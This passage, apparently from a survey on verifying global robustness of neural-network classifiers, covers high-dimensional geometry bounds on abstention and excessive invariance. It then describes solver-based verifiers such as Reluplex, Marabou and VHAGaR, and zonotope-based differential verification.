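On sets of 100 images from one class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one. The largest gain was 4.1 times, on an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, where the total time fell from about 24 hours to 6. The speed-up is useful for evaluating a test set, but the proofs still apply only to the chosen balls. For a full cover of the MNIST box, a speed-up of 4.1 times would reduce the work from 10⁵⁴⁸ separate checks to the equivalent of about 10⁵⁴⁷.

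## What high-dimensional geometry allows

The covering argument limits verifiers that rely on local queries, but geometry also limits the classifiers themselves, regardless of how they are trained. On some high-dimensional domains, any classifier that satisfies the abstention definition at a moderate ℓ2 radius must abstain on nearly every input unless one class dominates.

### Concentration of measure

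Suppose each input has 784 coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A typical input has norm about √784, or 28, and two independent inputs are typically about 40 apart. Yet if a set has half the probability, nearly every input lies within a distance of 3 from it. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, most of the probability lies close to any set that is not too small.

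The half-space x₁ ≤ 0 shows how this can happen. It has probability ½, and an input outside it is x₁ away from it, however long the input is. Since x₁ is a standard normal variable, it exceeds 3 with probability 0.13%, so 99.87% of inputs lie within a distance of 3 from the half-space.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974, extends this to sets of every shape. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. As Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, state it:

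if a set A has probability Φ(a), the inputs within ℓ2 distance r of A have probability at least Φ(a + r)

Half-spaces reach this minimum, and any other set of the same probability has at least as much probability within the same distance of it. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, so a distance of 3 covers as much probability in 784 dimensions as in one, although it is only about a tenth of the norm of a typical 784-dimensional input.

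### The price of abstention

Under the abstention definition, inputs that receive different classes must be more than ε apart. For two classes of equal probability, the inequality limits how often the classifier can answer:

1. Let A and B be the two class regions, each with probability p = Φ(a).
2. The inputs within ε of A have probability at least Φ(a + ε).
3. B contains none of these inputs, so p is at most 1 − Φ(a + ε), which equals Φ(−a − ε).
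4. Hence a ≤ −a − ε, so a ≤ −ε/2 and p ≤ Φ(−ε/2).

At ε = 3, each class has a probability of at most 6.7%, and the classifier abstains on about 87% of inputs. Adding classes does not help, because if ten classes are equally common, any five can be treated as one region and the other five as another, and the same bound applies to the two groups.

The one-input classifier from the comparison of definitions reaches the bound. It answers A when x₁ is above ε/2 and B when x₁ is below −ε/2, and does not use the other 783 coordinates. No network can answer more often on this domain unless its classes are unequal. At ε = 3, if class A takes half of the inputs, class B can have at most 0.13%.

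Confidence-based guarantees have the same limitation. Symmetric robustness is a special case of abstention, so at ε = 3 confident predictions for two equally common classes can cover at most 13% of inputs in total. Asymmetric robustness keeps confident inputs of different classes more than 2ε apart, which lowers the limit to 0.27%.

### Uniform inputs on a cube

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so uniform noise on the cube [0,1]^784 is a closer model of the domain a verifier covers. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derive the corresponding inequality by applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian input, which makes the input uniform on the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5. Two regions ε apart in the cube therefore come from Gaussian regions at least 2.5ε apart,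 and the limit for each class becomes Φ(−√(2π)ε/2), or about Φ(−1.25ε).

| ε (ℓ2) | Least abstention, Gaussian inputs | Least abstention, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 47% |
| 1 | 38% | 79% |
| 2 | 68% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 87% | 99.98% |

Part of the difference arises because uniform inputs are less spread out. A typical one is at a distance of only about 8 from the centre of the cube.

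The formula also holds for ℓ∞, where it is much less restrictive because the radii of interest are small. At ε = 0.1 it requires abstention on 10% of inputs, which is how often a classifier abstains if it looks at a single pixel and abstains between 0.45 and 0.55. A classifier that applies the same thresholds to the average brightness of all 784 pixels answers on only about one noise image in 800,000, because nearly all noise images have an average close to 0.5. Global robustness in ℓ∞ is therefore geometrically possible, but the single-pixel classifier that achieves it here has no practical use.

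### From noise to theorems about data

These bounds include noise images, while most of the theory concerns images a classifier is meant to handle. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task whose two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. It proves that if a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n in n dimensions. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this bound is about 0.10.

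They also trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet an attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

This theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, and one exists for the spheres. Placing the boundary at a norm of 1.15 classifies every point correctly, and no change smaller than 0.15 alters a point's class. Fawzi and colleagues prove a bound that covers even perfect classifiers by assuming that a generative model produces the data, turning a Gaussian vector into an image. If the model never stretches distances by more than a factor of L, and no class has more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image that the classifier puts in another class. The abstention bound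 also extends to generated images, because images more than ε apart come from vectors more than ε/L apart. Each of two equal classes therefore has at most a share Φ(−ε/2L) of the images.

Fawzi and colleagues studied a generator that produces CIFAR-10 images from 100 latent numbers. They calculate that, for any classifier, changes of at most 10% of an image's norm can alter the class of at least a quarter of the images. The corresponding changes were far smaller for real networks, at 0.2% of the norm for a network trained to resist attacks and about 0.02% for ordinary ones.

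Shafahi and colleagues need no generator. They assume that the images of a class have a density on the cube of at most U times the uniform density, and that the classifier assigns this class to at most half of the cube. With probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

the classifier either gets a random image of the class wrong or changes its answer within an ℓ2 distance of ε. For U = 1 and ε = 1, this probability is 99.3%. Shafahi and colleagues name two ways to escape the theorem. A classifier can decline to answer on most of the cube, or the images can occupy so little of it that U is enormous.

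### How much of the space real data fill

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that robustness requires the second of these conditions. If a classifier is correct under every ℓ2 change of up to ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, then at least one class has all but δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). Small volume alone is not sufficient, since two classes could share the same set. If the sets are also at least 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists.

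Real images do occupy tiny volumes. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, drew the smallest box they could around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average class box had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. U is then at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues falls below zero at realistic radii. (The formula above includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues to the exponent in the printed theorem.)

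The classes in standard datasets are also well separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes as 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. Attacks on these datasets usually have radii of 0.1 and 0.031, respectively. The paper proves that a classifier that compares an input's distances to the classes is correct and robust at every data point up to a radius of half the smallest distance between classes, which is 0.106 for the CIFAR-10 training images. If the classifier abstains wherever it is not robust up to this radius, it satisfies the abstention definition over the whole box at any ε below 0.212 and still classifies every training image correctly.

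The share of images a network can certify may differ greatly between real data and noise. An MNIST network by Leino and colleagues classified 63% of test images correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.58, so its classes are more than 3.16 apart. On uniform noise, a network with this separation and ten equally common classes can assign a class to at most about one image in 13,000 and must abstain on the rest.

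Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of training examples, there are families of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

Real networks also make mistakes much closer to the data than geometry requires. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of MNIST images and whose average ℓ2 distance from all the images is 6.59. A classifier that was wrong only in that half-space would be very robust. An ordinary convolutional network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest mistakes were only 1.3 away on average. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the geometry of spheres probably does not explain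 practical adversarial examples by itself.

Dimension still seems to matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures at several resolutions and looked for the smallest change that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For one attack-resistant network on the seed photographs, the mean squared change per colour value fell from 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. In ℓ2 distance, the change grew only from 2.9 to 3.2, while the norm of the images grew about sixfold. The experiments do not establish whether the cause lies in the data or in the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for various convolutional networks with random weights, which offers some support for the networks' role.

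### Excessive invariance

A large certified radius is desirable only if changes of that size do not change the true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. Given a test image, their program searched the dataset for the most similar image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, then moved the test image towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones.

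For 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit. The researchers gave the same images to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. The network returned the original test label for 96% of the program's 100 images but matched the viewers' labels for only 63%. It matched their labels for 12% of the handmade images.

The certificate was correct, since the network kept its answer throughout each certified ball. The mistake was to assume that the right answer also stays the same there. Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance, and more robust networks tended to have more of it. On the program's images that people labeled differently from the originals, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one designed to resist ℓ∞ changes.

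This result also weakens the argument from separated data. With changes of only 0.3, the program altered the digit people saw in 21% of images, although the closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart. The dataset contains centred, tidy digits and leaves out the ambiguous shapes between them. Its gaps therefore overstate the distance between the classes as people see them, and a radius that looks safe on the dataset may be too large for the task.

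A smaller radius avoids the worst cases, but no single radius is right for every change. Replacing a small object in a photograph and adding faint noise everywhere can have the same ℓ2 size, but only the first should change the network's answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks such changes correctly is as hard as solving the classification task. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced excessive invariance, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

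### Guarantees on noise

Images fill so little of the box that nearly all the inputs covered by a global guarantee for an image classifier are noise. One view is that the guarantee is wasted on these inputs, because nobody needs a stable label for random pixels and requiring one can raise the minimal margin for every photograph. Leino and colleagues likewise say that a classifier should ideally abstain only on inputs unlike the data.

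In principle, extending a robustness guarantee to noise need not reduce accuracy or certified robustness on real images. Leino and colleagues prove that if local Lipschitz bounds certify a classifier at a finite set of points, another classifier exists that gives the same answers at those points and can be certified at all of them with a single global bound. This second classifier's score grows steadily with distance from the boundary, so it has no unnecessarily steep regions. Training may not find such a classifier, and in practice networks with small Lipschitz constants lose accuracy.

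The main argument for including noise, given by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, is that a verifier would need a formal description of meaningful inputs to exclude noise. A generative model can supply a working definition, but it may omit real inputs. The full box contains every meaningful image, including those absent from every dataset.

Another argument is that attackers may choose any input, since the broadest definition of an adversarial example, which Tramèr and colleagues discuss, does not require them to start from a test image. This is a good reason to cover unusual but recognisable images, but a weaker reason to seek consistent answers on noise, because an attacker who can submit noise does not need to change a prediction. A network that confidently labels a patch of static as a stop sign can satisfy every definition of global robustness if it gives the neighbouring static the same label,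 so rejecting the static would help more than labelling it consistently.

The dispute matters much less in control tasks. The inputs to an ACAS Xu network describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and almost any combination within the permitted ranges could occur in a real encounter, so the whole box is meaningful. The geometry also requires little abstention, because useful radii are small. For two equally large classes on a five-dimensional cube, the bound at ε = 0.05 requires abstention on only about 5% of the volume.

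## Verifiers that put two copies of the network into one solver query

Geometry allows global guarantees at small radii but cannot establish that a particular network has one. The most direct way to check is self-composition, the two-copy method introduced in the first section. The verifier adds the negation of the property to the conditions on the two copies and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy them all. For output stability, the negation is that some logit differs by more than δ between the copies. Any solution includes a pair of inputs that violates the property, and a proof that no solution exists shows that the property holds on the whole domain.

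### Encoding a ReLU

Solvers handle linear conditions quickly, but a ReLU is not linear. Mixed-integer programming gets around this by giving each unit an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1. Let y be the unit's input, z its output, and l and u lower and upper limits on y, with l below 0 and u above it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use an encoding that Tjeng and colleagues developed for local robustness:

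- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ y
- z ≤ u · a
- z ≤ y − l · (1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth conditions force z to equal y, and the unit is on. If a is 0, the first and third force z to be 0, and the unit is off.

In the small two-input network from the first section, the second unit's input is x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1. The upper limits on its output are therefore z₂ ≤ a and z₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − a. The first unit's input, x₁ + x₂, is never negative, so that unit needs no extra variable. Two copies of this network have two such variables, which can take four combinations of values.

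The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unstable units, so solvers try to avoid checking most of them. They first let every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This relaxation allows some outputs that the real unit cannot produce, such as ½ from the second unit when its input is 0. If the relaxed problem contains no violation, the network has none. Otherwise the solver branches by fixing one a at 0 and then at 1. The relaxation is looser when l and u are far apart, as they usually are when the inputs range over the whole domain.

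### Reluplex and Marabou

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones deciding whether each ReLU is on or off. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts with values that violate some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables whose values may temporarily be inconsistent. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same ReLU five times.

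For example, suppose a verifier must check whether the network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) outputs at least 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0, so the output is too small. The solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two units, so the solver raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit's input is still 0, which a ReLU does not allow. The solver raises the input to 0.5.
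4. The unit's input is x, so the solver sets x to 0.5 and the second unit's input to −0.5.

Every condition now holds, and the solver has not split on either unit. In experiments on ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to settle all the others. They also compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, and four general-purpose logic solvers answered at most two each.

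Those queries involved one copy of the network. With two copies, Reluplex could check output stability only for small networks, partly because the inputs range over the whole domain. Larger regions can take much longer to verify. In local experiments by Katz and colleagues, proving robustness at one ACAS Xu input took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

Reluplex also computes with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when necessary, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

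Marabou, released in 2019, is the successor to Reluplex and also handles piecewise linear functions other than ReLU, such as the maximum of several values. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the original Reluplex algorithm to verify convolutional networks.

### Interleaved copies

In basic self-composition, only the inputs and outputs connect the two copies. An exact solver can work out how the hidden units are related, but a faster, approximate analysis loses that information. Wang, Huang and Zhu therefore add variables for the difference between the copies at every hidden unit. If a unit's input is y in one copy and y + Δy in the other, its output differs by

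Δz = max(0, y + Δy) − max(0, y)

This difference always lies between 0 and Δy, whatever y is. If Δy can range from l to u, with l at most 0 and u at least 0, two straight lines enclose all the possibilities:

l(u − Δy)/(u − l) ≤ Δz ≤ u(Δy − l)/(u − l)

In the small network, difference variables tighten the bound on how much logit A can change. With a radius of 0.1, the true maximum change is 0.2. A layer-by-layer analysis without difference variables only bounds z₁ between 0 and 2 and z₂ between 0 and 1, so it allows logit A to be 0 in one copy and 3 in the other. With difference variables, the same analysis limits the change in each hidden unit to 0.2, and therefore the change in logit A to 0.4.

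Analysing several layers together, in what Wang, Huang and Zhu call a window, tightens the bound further. If the two inputs change by d₁ and d₂, then z₁ changes by d₁ + d₂ and the straight-line limit for z₂ is (d₁ − d₂ + 0.2)/2, so the sum of these two expressions is at most 0.3. Longer windows lose less information but take longer to solve. Within each window, the method also keeps the exact 0-or-1 encoding for the units where the straight-line limits are least accurate.

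Wang, Huang and Zhu tested the method on networks that predict cars' fuel consumption, with a radius of 0.001. They compared it with the version of Reluplex built into Marabou and with an exact mixed-integer program.

| Hidden units | Reluplex | Exact mixed-integer program | Interleaved | True largest change | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
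| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |

The certified limits are 13% to 40% above the true values where those are known. For MNIST networks with 1,416, 3,872 and 5,824 hidden units, the method took 3.3 to 4.8 hours at a radius of 2/255. The true values for these networks are unknown, so Wang, Huang and Zhu compared the limits with the largest changes that an attack could produce on dataset images. For the two logits they report, the certified limit was 1.7 to 1.9 times the attack's result on the two smaller networks and 2.9 times on the largest. The true value lies between the attack's result and the certified limit. In 2023, they reported that a later version running on graphics processors handled all three networks within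 3 hours and narrowed these gaps by 9% to 60%.

A limit on output change is most useful when the output is a physical quantity. In a simulation by Wang, Huang and Zhu, one car follows another and a network estimates the distance between them from camera images. The controller is provably safe if the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. The verifier proved that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's largest error on unaltered dataset images was 0.0730, and the two add up to 0.1298, which is within the limit. However, only the 0.0568 is proved. An unfamiliar image could produce an error above 0.0730 without any attack, and the safety argument would then fail.

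### Adding softmax

Confidence-based definitions require the solver to handle softmax, which contains exponentials. Athavale and colleagues dealt with this in 2024 by approximating softmax with functions that Marabou accepts. The confidence in class i can be written exactly as

1/(1 + e^−(zᵢ − s))

where zᵢ is the class's logit and s is the logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials. With n classes, s lies between the highest other logit and that logit plus ln(n − 1). Replacing s with these two limits gives a lower and an upper bound on confidence. Athavale and colleagues then replace the remaining S-shaped curve with 35 straight segments, which are never more than 0.005 away from it. The total error in the confidence is at most

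(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 0.01

The first term is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold τ, the verifier must prove the property for the approximated network at τ minus this error, and the soundness theorem requires the approximated confidence to be above 0.5. With ten classes, τ would have to be greater than 1, so the method cannot certify any threshold for an MNIST or CIFAR-10 classifier. Athavale and colleagues report that it is limited to two to five outputs, but verifiers from 2026 can handle more outputs.

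Athavale and colleagues' four networks had up to 50 neurons each, and most queries finished in under a minute. For a network that rates credit applicants as good or bad risks, the verifier found violations at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved asymmetric robustness at 0.75. They state that the proof holds for all input distances. Taken literally, this makes the guarantee vacuous, because no input can then have a confidence above 0.75. Such an input would have to share its class with every other input, but the violations show that the network predicts both classes.

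The same method can check fairness by allowing a protected attribute to change instead of limiting the distance. Athavale and colleagues tested whether a change of ethnicity could alter a confident prediction by a three-class network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by criminal defendants. At a confidence threshold of 0.99, the verifier returned a counterexample in 26 seconds, but it was spurious because the real network's confidence on it was only 0.969. At 0.999, the verifier proved the property in nearly three hours. Because of the softmax approximation, it is unknown whether the property holds at thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999.

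### Searching for the minimal margin

Athavale and colleagues find the lowest safe threshold with a series of yes-or-no queries. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead treat the search as a single optimisation problem, which their tool VHAGaR passes to Gurobi. The minimal globally robust bound is defined by a statement about every input, which solvers cannot handle directly, so VHAGaR looks for the largest margin at which some allowed change flips the class. This margin differs from the minimal bound only by the computer's numerical precision.

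VHAGaR's optimisation problem contains two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input. VHAGaR maximises the margin of class c in the first copy, subject to another class winning in the second. It solves a separate problem for each rival class.

While it runs, Gurobi maintains lower and upper bounds on the true value. The lower bound is the largest margin among the flipped inputs found so far, so an actual pair of inputs supports it. The upper bound comes from the relaxed problem. A user can stop the solver at any time and still have valid bounds. If the bounds meet, the answer is exact.

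#### Dependencies between the copies

VHAGaR reduces the search by working out in advance how the copies are related. In the small network, the allowed change might be to blacken the second input by setting x₂ to 0. In the changed copy, the second unit's input is then x₁, which is never negative, so the unit is always on. The only 0-or-1 variable left is the one for the same unit in the original copy.

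Each input leaves that unit either on or off, so two calculations cover the whole domain. If the unit is on, logit A is 2x₁ before and after the change, so the class stays the same. If it is off, logit A falls from x₁ + x₂ to 2x₁, and class A can lose its lead only if 2x₁ is at most 1. The largest original margin, x₁ + x₂ − 1, is then 0.5, at the input (0.5, 1).

Covering part of an image with a black square leaves most pixels unchanged. Any first-layer unit that receives only unchanged pixels has the same value in both copies of the network, so the copies can share one variable for it. Some other units can only rise or only fall, depending on the signs of their weights, which rules out some on-off combinations. VHAGaR passes these relations from layer to layer. Where the signs do not determine the relation, it compares the unit's ranges in the two copies or solves a small optimisation problem.

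#### Attacks without a starting image

An ordinary attack looks for a change that flips the class of a given image. VHAGaR has no given image, so its attack adjusts both the images and the changes. The attack starts with up to 10,000 inputs from class c, drawn from a dataset and random noise and chosen to have a wide range of margins. Gradient steps then push each input towards a larger margin while keeping its changed version in the rival class. The largest margin found becomes the solver's initial lower bound, which lets the solver discard any part of the search that cannot exceed it. If more than 95% of the successful inputs have a unit in the same state, VHAGaR also passes that state to the solver as a suggested starting point.

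*Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness* (2019) had already used gradients and random sampling to search the whole input space for pairs of this kind, and found them in networks trained to resist local attacks. VHAGaR instead uses an attack to speed up a proof.

### VHAGaR's results

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate the method with an MNIST network. They ask how large the margin for the digit 2 must be to ensure that a black 3 × 3 square at the centre never makes the network classify the image as a 3. Within a three-hour limit, VHAGaR found the exact value. Without the dependencies and the attack, the same encoding left a gap of 10.1 between the bounds, and Marabou left a gap of 86.6.

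Across all their experiments, VHAGaR's average gap was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times as fast. These figures overstate the difference somewhat. Marabou answers yes-or-no questions, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had to add a binary search to make it look for a bound. Individual results are percentages of the largest margin the network can produce for a class, and the average gaps appear to use the same scale. All of Marabou's reported upper bounds are above 100%, so they exclude nothing. Replacing them with 100% would reduce the gap considerably without further verification. Many of Marabou's runs also ended at the three-hour time limit, so the speed ratio depends partly on that limit. The interleaved encoding would have been a useful comparison, but its code was not available.

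The dependencies speed up VHAGaR more than the attack does. The full tool was 78.6 times as fast as a version with the encoding alone, but only 1.7 times as fast as a version with the encoding and the dependencies.

The selected results below are averages over pairs of classes. The last column shows the largest margin of any image in the dataset, on the same percentage scale.

| Network | Neurons | Allowed change | Bounds on minimal margin | Minutes | Largest image margin |
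|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack-resistant | 100 | ℓ∞, radius 0.05 | 57–58% | 3.9 | 73% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | ℓ∞, radius 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 | 30% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | black 9 × 9 square near centre | 36% | 1.2 | 30% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | shift of 1 to 3 pixels each way | 93% | 3.8 | 30% |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | ℓ∞, radius 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 | 42% |
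| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664 | black 5 × 5 square in corner | 15–18% | 26 | 43% |

For the 550-neuron MNIST network, the bound for the large black square is 36%, while the highest margin of any dataset image is 30%, so on average this exact bound covers none of the images. The attack-resistant network has a higher bound, 58% at ℓ∞ radius 0.05, but its images have margins of up to 73%, so the guarantee covers at least some of them.

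The bounds for shifted images are surprisingly high, since shifting a digit by a few pixels hardly changes how it looks. They are probably high because VHAGaR also covers noise images. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel swaps black and white in every pixel, a much larger change than the same shift makes to a digit.

Results for particular pairs of classes can be more informative than averages. When a black 5 × 5 square covers part of the image, the 550-neuron network cannot mistake a 5 for a 4 if the margin is above 2, but the margin must be above 13 to rule out mistaking a 5 for a 0. A designer could use such figures to decide which confusions need attention.

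#### Comparison with sampling

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated the minimal margin from 70,000 random inputs, the same number as in the comparison with dataset images described earlier. VHAGaR took 115.9 times as long as the sampling methods, but its lower bounds were on average 25.6 times as high as the estimates from random inputs. For the large black square on the 550-neuron network, the dataset images gave 9%, the random inputs 1.7% and VHAGaR 36%.

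The random-input figure is low partly because it is an average over the samples, not the largest value found. The dataset figure is a maximum, but only over the images tested.

### Limits on size

A query's difficulty depends on more than the number of neurons. At the same radius, VHAGaR's two bounds nearly met in 4.9 minutes for the network with 2,077 neurons but were still far apart after three hours for the one with 550. A larger radius can make the search easier. At a radius of 0.5, the query for the 550-neuron network took 1.2 minutes. Perturbations of that size can flip the classification of inputs with nearly the largest possible margin, so the two bounds meet quickly.

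The type of change matters too. A black square leaves most pixels equal in the two copies, whereas an ℓ∞ change can alter all of them, which leaves VHAGaR few dependencies to use. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's CIFAR-10 results cover black squares and patches of altered pixels, but not ℓ∞ changes to the whole image.

All these networks are small by current standards. The largest network in VHAGaR's experiments had 2,077 neurons, and the experiments used a server with two terabytes of memory and eight graphics processors. Commonly used image classifiers can have millions of ReLUs, and two-copy queries have not produced an exact global result for any network near that size.

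## Verifiers that track the difference between two runs

Exact two-copy queries become too slow for networks of more than a few thousand units. Computing a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer, is much faster, but doing this separately for each run ignores how close the two inputs are. In the small two-input network, even the exact range of logit A, 0 to 2, only limits its change to 2 at every radius, while the true maximum change at a radius of 0.1 is 0.2.

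Differential verification keeps that fact by carrying a bound on the difference between the runs from each layer to the next. Both runs use the same weights and biases, so the biases cancel and the difference between two weighted sums is the weighted sum of the differences. Only the ReLUs need an approximation. Wang, Huang and Zhu use difference variables to do this. In their example with two inputs and three ReLUs, bounding the runs separately gave a range for the output change that was 7.5 or 10.9 times too wide, depending on the method. Tracking differences reduced these factors to 1.5 and 1.38.

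The technique was first used to compare two networks on the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) applies it to closely related networks, such as a network before and after pruning. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) combines it with zonotopes, a way of describing sets. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues adapted the resulting tool, VeryDiff, into TwoSafe, which compares one network's outputs on two inputs.

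### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of all points of the form

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

where c is a fixed centre, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each e is a number that varies freely between −1 and 1. The unit square is the zonotope x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. The range of any coordinate is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

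Unlike separate ranges, zonotopes record how quantities depend on each other. In the small network, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2 and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. Adding these ranges puts the sum of the two expressions between −1 and 3. Adding the zonotope formulas cancels e₂ and gives 1 + e₁, which has the correct range of 0 to 2.

An unstable ReLU breaks this exactness. The second hidden unit has the input y = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, which runs from −1 to 1, and its output max(0, y) always lies between y/2 and y/2 + 0.5. The zonotope covers this strip with the formula y/2 + 0.25 + 0.25e₃, where e₃ is a new number that gives the position within the strip. Logit A becomes 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, with a range of 0 to 2.5. (The range of 0 to 3 in the first section comes from a printed example whose error term is twice as large as the standard formula requires.)

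When two copies of the network are compared, each copy gets its own new number e₃, even if both receive the same input. Subtracting one logit from the other then leaves 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₃′, which can be as large as 0.5, although the runs are identical. A differential zonotope, a third zonotope that tracks the difference between the runs, avoids this error. The difference is 0 at the unit's input, so it is also 0 at the output.

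The rule for passing a difference through a ReLU depends on the state of the unit in each run. The difference stays the same if the unit is on in both runs and becomes 0 if it is off in both. If the unit is off in one run, the difference is the other run's output, up to sign. The remaining cases need a new error term. When the unit is unstable in both runs, the rule uses the fact that the output difference lies between 0 and the input difference.

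### Encoding two nearby inputs

When VeryDiff compares two networks, both receive the same input, so the difference starts at 0. For global robustness, the starting zonotopes must describe exactly the pairs of inputs within ε of each other. Athavale and colleagues show how several natural encodings fail for a single coordinate between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1.

| Encoding | x | x′ | Tracked difference | Problem |
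|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared generator | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.1e₂ | Misses every pair of unequal inputs |
| Separate generators | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₂ | 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ | Allows differences of up to 1 |
| Separate generators, independent difference | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₂ | 0.1e₃ | Loses the link between inputs and difference |
| Extra generator for x′ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.1e₂ | −0.1e₂ | Lets x′ run from −0.1 to 1.1 |
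| Halo | 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05a | 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05b | 0.05a − 0.05b | None |

The shared generator is unsound. The final check requires the tracked difference to equal x − x′, which is always 0 in this encoding, so the verifier would never cover the pair 0 and 0.1. The extra generator for x′ is sound, but it can produce counterexamples outside the domain. Shrinking the common term to 0.4e₁ would keep x′ inside the domain, but x would then range only from 0.1 to 0.9, so the encoding would again be unsound.

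The independent encoding gives the right range for the difference but loses precision later, because the ReLU rules combine the difference with the inputs. For example, the rules may use the range of the difference minus x/2. The independent encoding gives −0.6 to 0.1 for this range, while the halo encoding gives the exact range, −0.55 to 0.05.

In the halo encoding, p moves both inputs together, while a and b move each input separately by up to 0.05. The inputs therefore stay within 0.1 of each other and between 0 and 1. The encoding also produces every pair that meets these conditions. If the pair's midpoint is between 0.05 and 0.95, p can place both inputs there, and a and b can move each one to its own value. Otherwise, setting p to −1 or 1 works. Athavale and colleagues checked the general proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

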